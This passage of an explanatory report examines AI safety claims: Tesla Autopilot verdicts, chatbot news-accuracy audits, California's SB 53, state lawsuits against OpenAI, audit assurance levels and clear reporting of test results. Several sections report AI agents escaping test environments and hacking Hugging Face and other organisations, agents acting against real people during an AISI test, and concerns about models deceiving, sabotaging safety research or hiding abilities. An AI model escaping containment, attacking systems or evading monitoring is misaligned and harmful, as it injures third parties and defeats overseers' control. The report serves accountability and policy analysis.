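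Stempel (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation but kept the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because the risks might be hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla has appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company blames the driver's recklessness. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety.

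The verdict is good evidence that overreliance on a partly automated system can contribute to a death, but not that a particular advertisement contributed to one. It also provides little evidence about how often such deaths occur or whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes.

Harm is easier to trace with cars than with chatbots. An attentive driver can see a parked vehicle, but a patient often can't tell whether a diagnosis is wrong. The car in Florida recorded its speed and alerts until impact. Bad advice from a chatbot may lead to harm weeks later, after the user has also talked to friends and searched online. This may complicate the lawsuits over ChatGPT. Tesla's disputed claims also differ because they were product names and advertisements, not safety test results.

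### News from chatbots

About one in ten American adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes. Shen, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions covered details of stories that six regional BBC services had published, mostly within the previous 24 hours. Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash highest at 95.6%. (The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to write the questions, so they advise against reading much into its small lead.)

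The high scores hid large differences between users. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports average accuracy of 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other languages. The chatbots could read Hindi well, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English source instead. Accuracy also fell by 16 to 17% on average when chatbots had to write their own answers, as they do for ordinary users.

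Chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small factual mistake, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. On American and Canadian news, four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on properly worded questions, but between 19% (OpenAI's GPT-5) and 70% on questions with a false detail. People often misremember the news, so the questions with false details may be closer to real use, although nobody measured how often users make such mistakes.

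The figures may make some errors look more serious than they are, because the researchers marked answers against particular BBC articles. In 32.7% of errors, the chatbot had used a different source on the same topic. In one example, BBC Hindi put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while a chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site. A reader who saw only "10%" would have had little or no indication that the sources disagreed.

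Stanford HAI concludes that "trust is running ahead of reliability" and cites a survey of Americans who get news from chatbots. About half had seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. Many users had noticed problems, so their trust wasn't blind, but they may have missed many others. If a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong, someone who asks one question a week has a 93% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Many of the people who reported no inaccuracies had therefore probably received some, unless they rarely used chatbots or asked easier questions than the researchers did.

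The audit is good evidence that users encounter errors that a headline score hides. But it had no human readers, so it can't show whether anyone believed a wrong answer, repeated it or acted on it.

### The costs of too little trust

People also lose out when they refuse useful help, but this is easy to overlook because nobody sees the better decision they would have made. The hotel-review and game-show experiments measured this loss. People who knew they had a fairly good adviser still scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower than they would have by always following it.

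Stated worry is a poor guide to whether people refuse a tool. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) surveyed 275 Australians. Of these, 62.9% worried that errors by AI tools might put their health at risk, and only 16.4% had high or very high trust in AI in healthcare. Yet when participants compared a consultation summary written by AI with one written by a clinician, they strongly preferred the AI's, and they were barely better than chance at telling which was which.

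Most participants (68.4%) said they would prefer an AI summary to no summary, while 12.4% disagreed. Those who disagreed might miss useful information about their health or avoid a harmful mistake, depending on how accurate the summaries are. 88% of participants would be more comfortable if a doctor checked the summary first. Wanting this check seems sensible when the tool may be wrong, and a campaign to raise trust in AI could make people less insistent on it. The sample was well educated and used to technology, so refusal may be more common among other patients.

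People may also dismiss correct warnings. During the three months McGee owned his Tesla, it recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On his last drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. The warnings were well founded, but they didn't stop him. One driver's record can't show whether repetition made him less attentive to the warnings or he had never taken them seriously. An experiment to find out would have to vary how often drivers hear an alarm and measure how they respond to one that matters.

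False alarms are likely to make people pay less attention to a chatbot's warnings, even if it catches every emergency, and especially when emergencies are rare. In another invented example, 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 10 of them have an emergency. The chatbot sends all 10 to hospital, but also sends 20% of the other 990, or 198 people. Only 10 of its 208 urgent warnings, about 5%, are justified. After several needless trips to hospital, a user may reasonably ignore the next warning and miss a real emergency.

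Ignoring a warning can also hurt people who never use the system. If a hospital's managers had dismissed the claims about Mythos as marketing and left outdated computers online, an attacker could have exploited those computers and harmed patients, even if the hospital didn't use AI.

### Tracing harm back to a safety claim

To show that a published safety claim led to harm, an investigator would have to prove that someone saw it, that it changed what they did, and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Even proving that people saw the claim can be difficult. In October 2026 an American appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californian Tesla buyers sue as a group over the company's self-driving claims. A lower court had thought it likely that the buyers had seen Tesla's statement about the cars' hardware on its website, but Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks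 Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the appeals judges wanted proof that all of them had. The judges did not rule on whether the claims were false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

Showing that a claim changed someone's behaviour is harder still. *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) concerned a driver who died when his Tesla hit a fire engine. The judge called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", but for any other statement by Tesla he required evidence that the driver had relied on that particular statement. Tesla settled confidentially in 2026, so no jury weighed such evidence. The judge had decided only that the allegation about the name was plausible enough for the case to continue, but the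 Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) ("Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 2023 Autopilot crash, avoiding jury trial") that he had found the name misleading.

The available studies each cover part of the route from claim to harm:

| Evidence | Did people see a claim? | Did it change what they did? | Was there harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel-review and game-show experiments | Yes, a score assigned at random | Yes | A lost bonus at most |
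| IIHS survey of names | Yes, a name assigned at random | Only opinions measured | Not studied |
| Florida crash | Name and probably videos, but no evidence of the commercial | Disputed | One death and one serious injury |
| Medical study by Bean and colleagues | No safety claim tested | Not applicable | Worse answers about invented patients |
| Shen and colleagues | No readers | Not studied | Wrong answers only |

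None of these studies tracks people who read a published AI safety result to see what they decide and whether harm follows. Combining the studies would require assumptions about each missing step, and people don't always act on what they seem to trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. Many people may already have firm views on giving, so advice might matter more for an unfamiliar medical problem.

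An experiment that measured harm directly would need an enormous number of people. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users normally comes to serious harm in a year, and seeing a reassuring safety score raises the rate to 1.5 in 10,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. This gives about 785,000 people per group. Researchers would have to measure risky reliance instead, such as whether a user checks a drug dose before taking it.

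Tesla's change of marketing in California may allow a smaller study. Researchers could compare the attentiveness of people who bought their cars before and after the company dropped the name "Autopilot", and check whether the same change appeared in places where Tesla kept the name longer. New buyers may still know the old name, and software updates could change driving habits at the same time. But if attentiveness improved only where Tesla had dropped the name, the name would be a likely cause. Researchers could use Tesla's records of strikeouts to measure attentiveness.

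## What holds developers to their safety claims?

People who say an AI product harmed them can rarely prove that a particular safety claim caused the harm, so their lawsuits are a weak check on what developers promise. A government can act without that proof if it shows that a claim was false, misleading or unsupported. American states have begun to take developers to court, but they have no routine way to find out whether a safety claim is true. Outside auditors can examine a claim before anyone relies on it, but most can see only what the developer allows.

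### The American test for a deceptive claim

Federal law bans deceptive business practices. Since 1983, the FTC, which acted against Workado's AI detector, has considered a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead or that any particular customer believed the claim. Tesla's customers faced a harder task in their class action, because the appeals court wanted proof that all of them had seen the company's statement.

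A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement cites tests, the company must have tests that support what the advertisement says about them. An advertised refusal rate must therefore come from a test that measures what buyers will think the rate means. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order, as it did against Workado, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order.

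Slogans are harder to challenge in court than numbers. American courts let companies praise themselves in terms too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. For example, "built with safety in mind" describes a developer's intention, which may have been real even if its chatbot later hurt someone. Companies therefore have a legal reason to replace figures with slogans. But a slogan can also imply facts. On a page for parents, "built with safety in mind" might suggest that the company has tested how the chatbot treats teenagers.

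### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, bars developers of "frontier models" from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and tell the truth about whether they follow it.

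SB 53 defines catastrophe narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer that lied about how often its chatbot invents facts would not break this law. Brundage and colleagues note that the law also leaves out emotional dependence on AI and its role in self-harm, which are central to the states' lawsuits against OpenAI.

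A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One maximum penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large, which earns about $1.4 million a day. The ban on misleading statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

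The Attorney General also has to find out that a statement is false. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. SB 53 does forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An earlier draft, described in another California State Assembly analysis, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

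Suppose a company thinks the Attorney General has a 20% chance of discovering a false statement. Its expected fine under SB 53 is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000. Damage to its reputation or a separate lawsuit could cost far more, so the company may still have good reason to be honest, but the fine is only a small part of that reason.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, little more than a month after the law took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project said those rules required special safeguards to stop such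 a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked that ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

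Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it must also be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company has said that it has no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argues that this evidence can't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

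The good-faith exemption may give OpenAI only limited protection, because it covers misleading statements but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, even if OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading. The court might also have to decide whether the explanation in the safety report clarified the framework or changed it, because SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

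The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint remains an allegation. But the complaint reveals a weakness in the law, which lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company decide how strict to be. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, summarised the requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Critics can hold a developer to a precise promise much more easily than to a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Other companies could learn from the dispute to write more clearly, or to promise less.

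### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot from the company's website describing ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", followed by a footnote that reads "Not so." The footnote cites OpenAI's page of resources for parents. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and chief executive Sam Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says the company's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

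In its most specific allegation about testing, Florida claims that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to a day before a competing Google release and did one week of safety evaluation instead of the months required. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said that colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. It also says that the team responsible for catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed".

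If these allegations are true, they would help Florida show that OpenAI's safety claims were more than puffery, because parents could reasonably expect the company to have taken the time its own staff thought necessary. But Florida bases the allegations largely on news reports and former employees' public statements, and it pleads them "upon information and belief", not from direct knowledge. Florida also blames the technology too much in places. It cites the medical study by Bean and colleagues as evidence that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves, although many of the problems in that study arose from how users and models interacted.

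OpenAI told NPR that it had built protections for minors into its products, including parental tools and a system that predicts users' ages. When the system can't predict with confidence that a user is an adult, ChatGPT uses its more protective settings. Florida alleges that the free version has no age verification at all. Both accounts could be accurate, since predicting a user's age is different from verifying it, but a parent who read "built with safety in mind" would want to know whether OpenAI verifies ages or only predicts them.

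Florida's first two claims allege unfair and unconscionable practices, so the state may not need to prove every slogan false. Under Florida law, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The state lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice in itself. A judge who considered "built with safety in mind" too vague to be deceptive could still let the claim about testing proceed.

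The possible penalty is much harder to estimate than under SB 53. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including violations that the company should have known were unfair or deceptive. NPR quotes the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, as saying penalties could reach billions of dollars. A $1 billion penalty would require at least 100,000 violations. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, so penalties could reach that total if each affected user counts as a violation, but not if each advertisement does.

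### Eight more states, then California

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws. An Associated Press story carried by KSAT reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, a longer version of the story in Arab News, also reports an allegation that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

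The states want civil penalties and court orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arkansas also asked for limits on testing advanced AI and developing self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. The court orders could affect future customers more than the penalties would, especially if they required OpenAI to have evidence for each claim, as Workado's order did.

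OpenAI said it already had safeguards for children, would keep improving them, and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the teenagers in the lawsuits, because it could be that low even if one in every 100 teenagers used the chatbot for five hours a day, which would add only three minutes to the average.

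The states may be suing over a product that has since changed. Arab News notes that all their allegations could date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of those protections did not work as intended. A court could still penalize OpenAI for earlier failures, but it would need evidence about the current product to decide whether to restrict the company's current claims.

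California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had already subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation of several incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

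*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of its suit against OpenAI, alleged that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had earlier called it a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments. Attorney General Rob Bonta stressed that Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to the Swiss site cash.ch.

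The legal claims that the Los Angeles Times describes are based on public nuisance and a general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, not on SB 53. SB 53, the newer law, may have been a poor fit because its definition of catastrophe excludes an attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage. As of mid-November, the allegations in all ten states' lawsuits were still unproven.

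### Would developers simply say less?

A commenter on the post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the law's ban on misleading statements will make companies avoid discussing catastrophic risk. A company may find it safer to say nothing in interviews and blog posts than to defend every sentence in court, particularly if its honest view contradicts prevailing opinion. If so, the public would hear less from the people who know most about the models.

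SB 53's disclosure duties partly answer this objection. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement before or when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Failing to publish a required document carries the same maximum penalty as lying in it, so a large developer can't avoid liability by saying nothing about catastrophic risk when it releases a model.

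A developer can still disclose very little. Its summary may be short, and it may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, although it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. It sends its assessments of models used only inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months, and the public can't request them. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. They don't have to discuss catastrophic risk, and they have less to fear if they do, because the act's penalties don't apply to them.

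The objection has more force when speech is voluntary. The good-faith exemption covers an executive who tells an interviewer, on reasonable grounds, that catastrophe is unlikely, but a cautious lawyer may still advise her to decline the question. General consumer law can also discourage developers from publishing ordinary safety scores. A developer worried about its claims on how its chatbot treats teenagers could stop publishing them, and SB 53 would not require it to resume. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing what companies volunteered about catastrophic and other risks before and after January 2026, though they would have to allow for the summer's incidents, which gave companies other reasons to change what they said.

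### Four levels of assurance

However much a developer discloses, readers still have to take its word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident outside auditors can be in their conclusions. The researchers' cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
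|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a software interface, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test records, the model with all safeguards removed, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret models or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
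| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internal workings of every model, training data, continuous monitoring and any staff member or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all computing hardware, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

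At AAL-1, auditors might conclude that in three weeks they found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they would be relying heavily on what the company told them. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which could expose a developer that had published only its best results. At AAL-4, the conclusions should hold up even if the company has been trying to deceive the auditors.

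Levels such as AAL-3 measure an auditor's confidence in a conclusion, not safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, so "AAL-3" in an advertisement would be meaningless without the auditor's finding.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they considered only AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 might become so by the middle of the year. They expected the higher levels no earlier than 2027, and only with large investments. They regard METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples of AAL-1. Even AAL-1 costs more than the $200,000 expected penalty in the example above, so a company comparing only those two figures would skip the audit.

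An audit can also be accurate and still mislead people about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people treat a finding about one part as a finding about everything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so an audit confined to the public version of ChatGPT could have been accurate without revealing the danger. An audit can also become outdated, since a company can change a filter or give a model a new tool the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit certificates to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

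### Who pays, who picks the tests and who publishes

Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. A contract can guarantee payment whatever the result, but the auditor may still soften a finding in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want the field to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

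Auditors in other fields often limit how much they earn from any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor that earned the same from every client would need at least 11 clients to stay below 10%, or seven to stay below 15%. There are few frontier developers, so a firm that audits only them might not find enough clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, although a firm could also take on other kinds of clients. Experts are also scarce, and many of the people qualified to audit a developer own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let specialists who own shares assist if they disclose their holdings.

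A developer that chooses the tests can influence the result without paying for a favourable opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and run them where the company can't watch, so that it can't train a model to pass. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Evaluators' right to publish matters just as much. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers can't check whether other testers who need a developer's approval change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors but not influence the findings. The public would get a redacted version of the report, and the company's board would get the full version. SB 53 demands much less, requiring a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators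 were involved but not to publish their reports. The developer could therefore disclose that a respected firm had tested the model and leave out the firm's objections.

### Testers make mistakes too

Several companies suffered intrusions in 2026 because of badly contained tests. cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* ("California sues OpenAI over hacking attacks") reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other companies' systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The cash.ch article doesn't identify who set up the tests, so readers can't tell from it how much of the blame belongs to outsiders. Responsibility is clearer in AISI's July incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations during the institute's own routine test.

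These cases show that an outside tester can be independent of a developer and still run a test badly. Outsiders aren't necessarily more careless than developers, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. A configuration mistake can also distort a score, as when AISI gave models a better starting position than intended in its simulated network.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw the accreditation of firms that do poor work. They model it on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They also want legal protection for auditors who test in good faith, provided they follow established good practice. Without that condition, a company whose systems were damaged by a test could have nobody to sue.

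### Audit duties and voluntary pledges

Most Americans tell pollsters they want independent testing before release, but the law is only beginning to require outside audits. Illinois will require them starting in 2028, and California is creating a registry of AI auditors. How much the public learns from either measure depends on how much access auditors get. If an audit law required only a few weeks of access to a model's software interface, developers could comply without revealing how they make safety decisions. A registry can help customers identify an auditor, but they would also need to know what the auditor saw and who paid for the work.

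Some developers have promised more than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could notice an ignored warning or a rushed decision that a test of the finished model would not reveal. Whether this amounts to AAL-2, AAL-3 or neither will depend on the evaluators' contracts, especially whether they can investigate a problem in any part of the company and publish without permission.

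On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News reports that the document, described as a "statement of principles", commits the companies voluntarily to "robust internal controls". It also covers outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that breaks it may lose public trust, though outsiders could struggle to notice when internal controls fail.

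Existing law could still give voluntary promises some force. If a company advertises that it follows the accord when it doesn't, a regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive. If a large developer writes its pledge on embedded evaluators into its SB 53 framework, it has to keep it or publish a revised framework explaining why it dropped the pledge. Anthropic was free to abandon its commitment to pause training, and a company could still do the same under SB 53, but it would have to do so publicly. That protection depends on the state law surviving. CBS News reports that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

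## How can test results be explained clearly to non-experts?

A law can require a developer to publish a summary of its tests and punish it for lying, but a parent or a school may still be unable to tell from an honest summary what the developer tested. Drug advertisements pose a similar problem, and medical researchers have run randomised trials of different ways to explain a drug's benefits and risks. Nobody appears to have run comparable trials with AI safety results, so the best available method draws on medicine and official statistics.

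### What a reader needs to know

Before relying on a test result, a reader needs answers to seven questions:

- What did the testers have the system do, in what setting, and which version did they test?
- How many times did they test it, and how many times did it fail?
- How far might the true failure rate be from the measured one?
- What did they leave out that users or attackers are likely to try?
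- Which safeguards were on?
- Who ran the test, and who paid for it?
- What decision does the result support?

Misleading safety claims usually omit at least one detail that readers need to interpret the result. Workado advertised 98% accuracy without stating the test setting, and Gemma-4's 100% score was reported without the number of questions. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs, but AISI had switched off the filters, which changes what that figure means.

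Developers can easily skip the question of which decisions a test result can inform, but answering it keeps them from drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow test. For example, a test of single requests can show a developer which answers to fix, but a parent deciding whether a teenager can use a chatbot alone needs evidence about long conversations with teenagers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer advertises that "our model passes 99% of safety tests". In this invented case, its staff wrote 2,000 harmful requests in English and sent each one once, with all safeguards on. The chatbot answered 20 of them. Twelve of those 20 were among the 100 requests about self-harm. A clearer report could have this headline:

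**Chatbot answered 20 of 2,000 harmful requests in its developer's own test**

A three-sentence summary would follow:

> A developer sent its chatbot 2,000 harmful requests, and the chatbot answered 20 of them, including 12 of the 100 about self-harm. The developer sent single requests in English with all safeguards on, and did not test long conversations, other languages or repeated attempts to get past the safeguards. The result is a good reason to fix the chatbot's answers about self-harm, but it is not enough to decide whether teenagers can safely use the chatbot alone.

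A small table would hold the details:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 4.2, March |
| Harmful requests answered | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| Harmful requests refused | 1,980 of 2,000 (99%) |
| Likely range for similar requests | 6 to 14 answered in every 1,000 |
| Requests about self-harm answered | 12 of 100 (likely range 6 to 18) |
| Other harmful requests answered | 8 of 1,900 |
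| Safeguards | All on |
| Not tested | Long conversations, other languages, repeated attacks, refusals of innocent requests |
| Who ran and paid for the test | The developer |

The headline uses "harmful requests" instead of "safety tests" because a reader could take the advertisement to mean that the model had passed 99 of 100 different tests, on subjects from cyberattacks to privacy. It uses "answered" instead of "passes" because the developer never said what counted as a pass. It also mentions that the developer ran the test, because many people will read only the headline.

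The headline reports failures and the advertisement reported successes, so they can leave different impressions of the same test. Researchers in Geneva asked doctors and recently hospitalised patients to interpret an imaginary drug trial. Some read that 96% of patients survived with the new drug and 94% with the old one, while others read that 4% died instead of 6%. Others read only that the new drug cut deaths by a third. ACP's *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that the framing biased doctors about as much as patients, and that people made the most accurate decisions when they had all three figures. The table therefore gives both refusals and answers. A developer comparing two versions should also give the counts for each, because the same improvement can sound trivial as a rise from 98% to 99% but dramatic as "half as many failures".

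The likely range comes from a standard approximation, in which p is the measured failure rate and n the number of requests:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01 ± 0.004

This gives a range of 0.6% to 1.4%, or 6 to 14 in every 1,000. If the chatbot had answered none of the requests, the developer would use the rule of three instead. Both methods are reliable only if the test requests resemble real ones.

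The table lists self-harm separately because its failure rate was 12%, compared with 0.4% for all other subjects, and the 1% average hides that difference. Developers should be careful about singling out a category after seeing the results, since the worst of 20 categories will look bad even if the differences are due to chance. But at the average rate, 100 self-harm requests would produce about one failure, and chance can hardly explain the 12 that occurred.

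People readily extend a result beyond what it covers, as shoppers did when they treated a seal for a website's business practices as a sign of good products. The summary therefore lists what the developer left out. Readers would still need to know how harmful the 20 answers were. One might contain a workable method of suicide, while another might be only a sympathetic reply that a scoring program had mistaken for help with suicide.

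### Drug facts boxes

The table in the example resembles the drug facts box, designed by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin. The box shows how people fared with and without a drug, and Dartmouth Medicine compares it to the nutrition panel on packaged food. Schwartz and Woloshin's team tested it in two national randomised trials, published in 2009. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes one trial, in which 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with either a facts box or the usual "brief summary". According to the researchers' own account in HCPLive, most people who saw the box chose the right drug, while most of the others chose the wrong one. ACP's *Framing risks, benefits perilous for physicians and patients* (2012) reports that in the other trial, on drugs that prevent disease, nearly three-quarters of those who saw the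 box judged the benefit correctly.

In these trials, the usual summaries lacked figures on how well the drugs worked, so the box may have helped by supplying the numbers, by arranging them in a table, or both. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) tested the effect of the table alone. Its 2,305 participants, all UK residents, received information about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults, half in a facts box and half as ordinary text with the same content. With the information still in front of them, people answered 79.6% of 12 questions correctly from the box and 69.7% from the text, a difference of just over one question. The box appeared to help people at every level of education.

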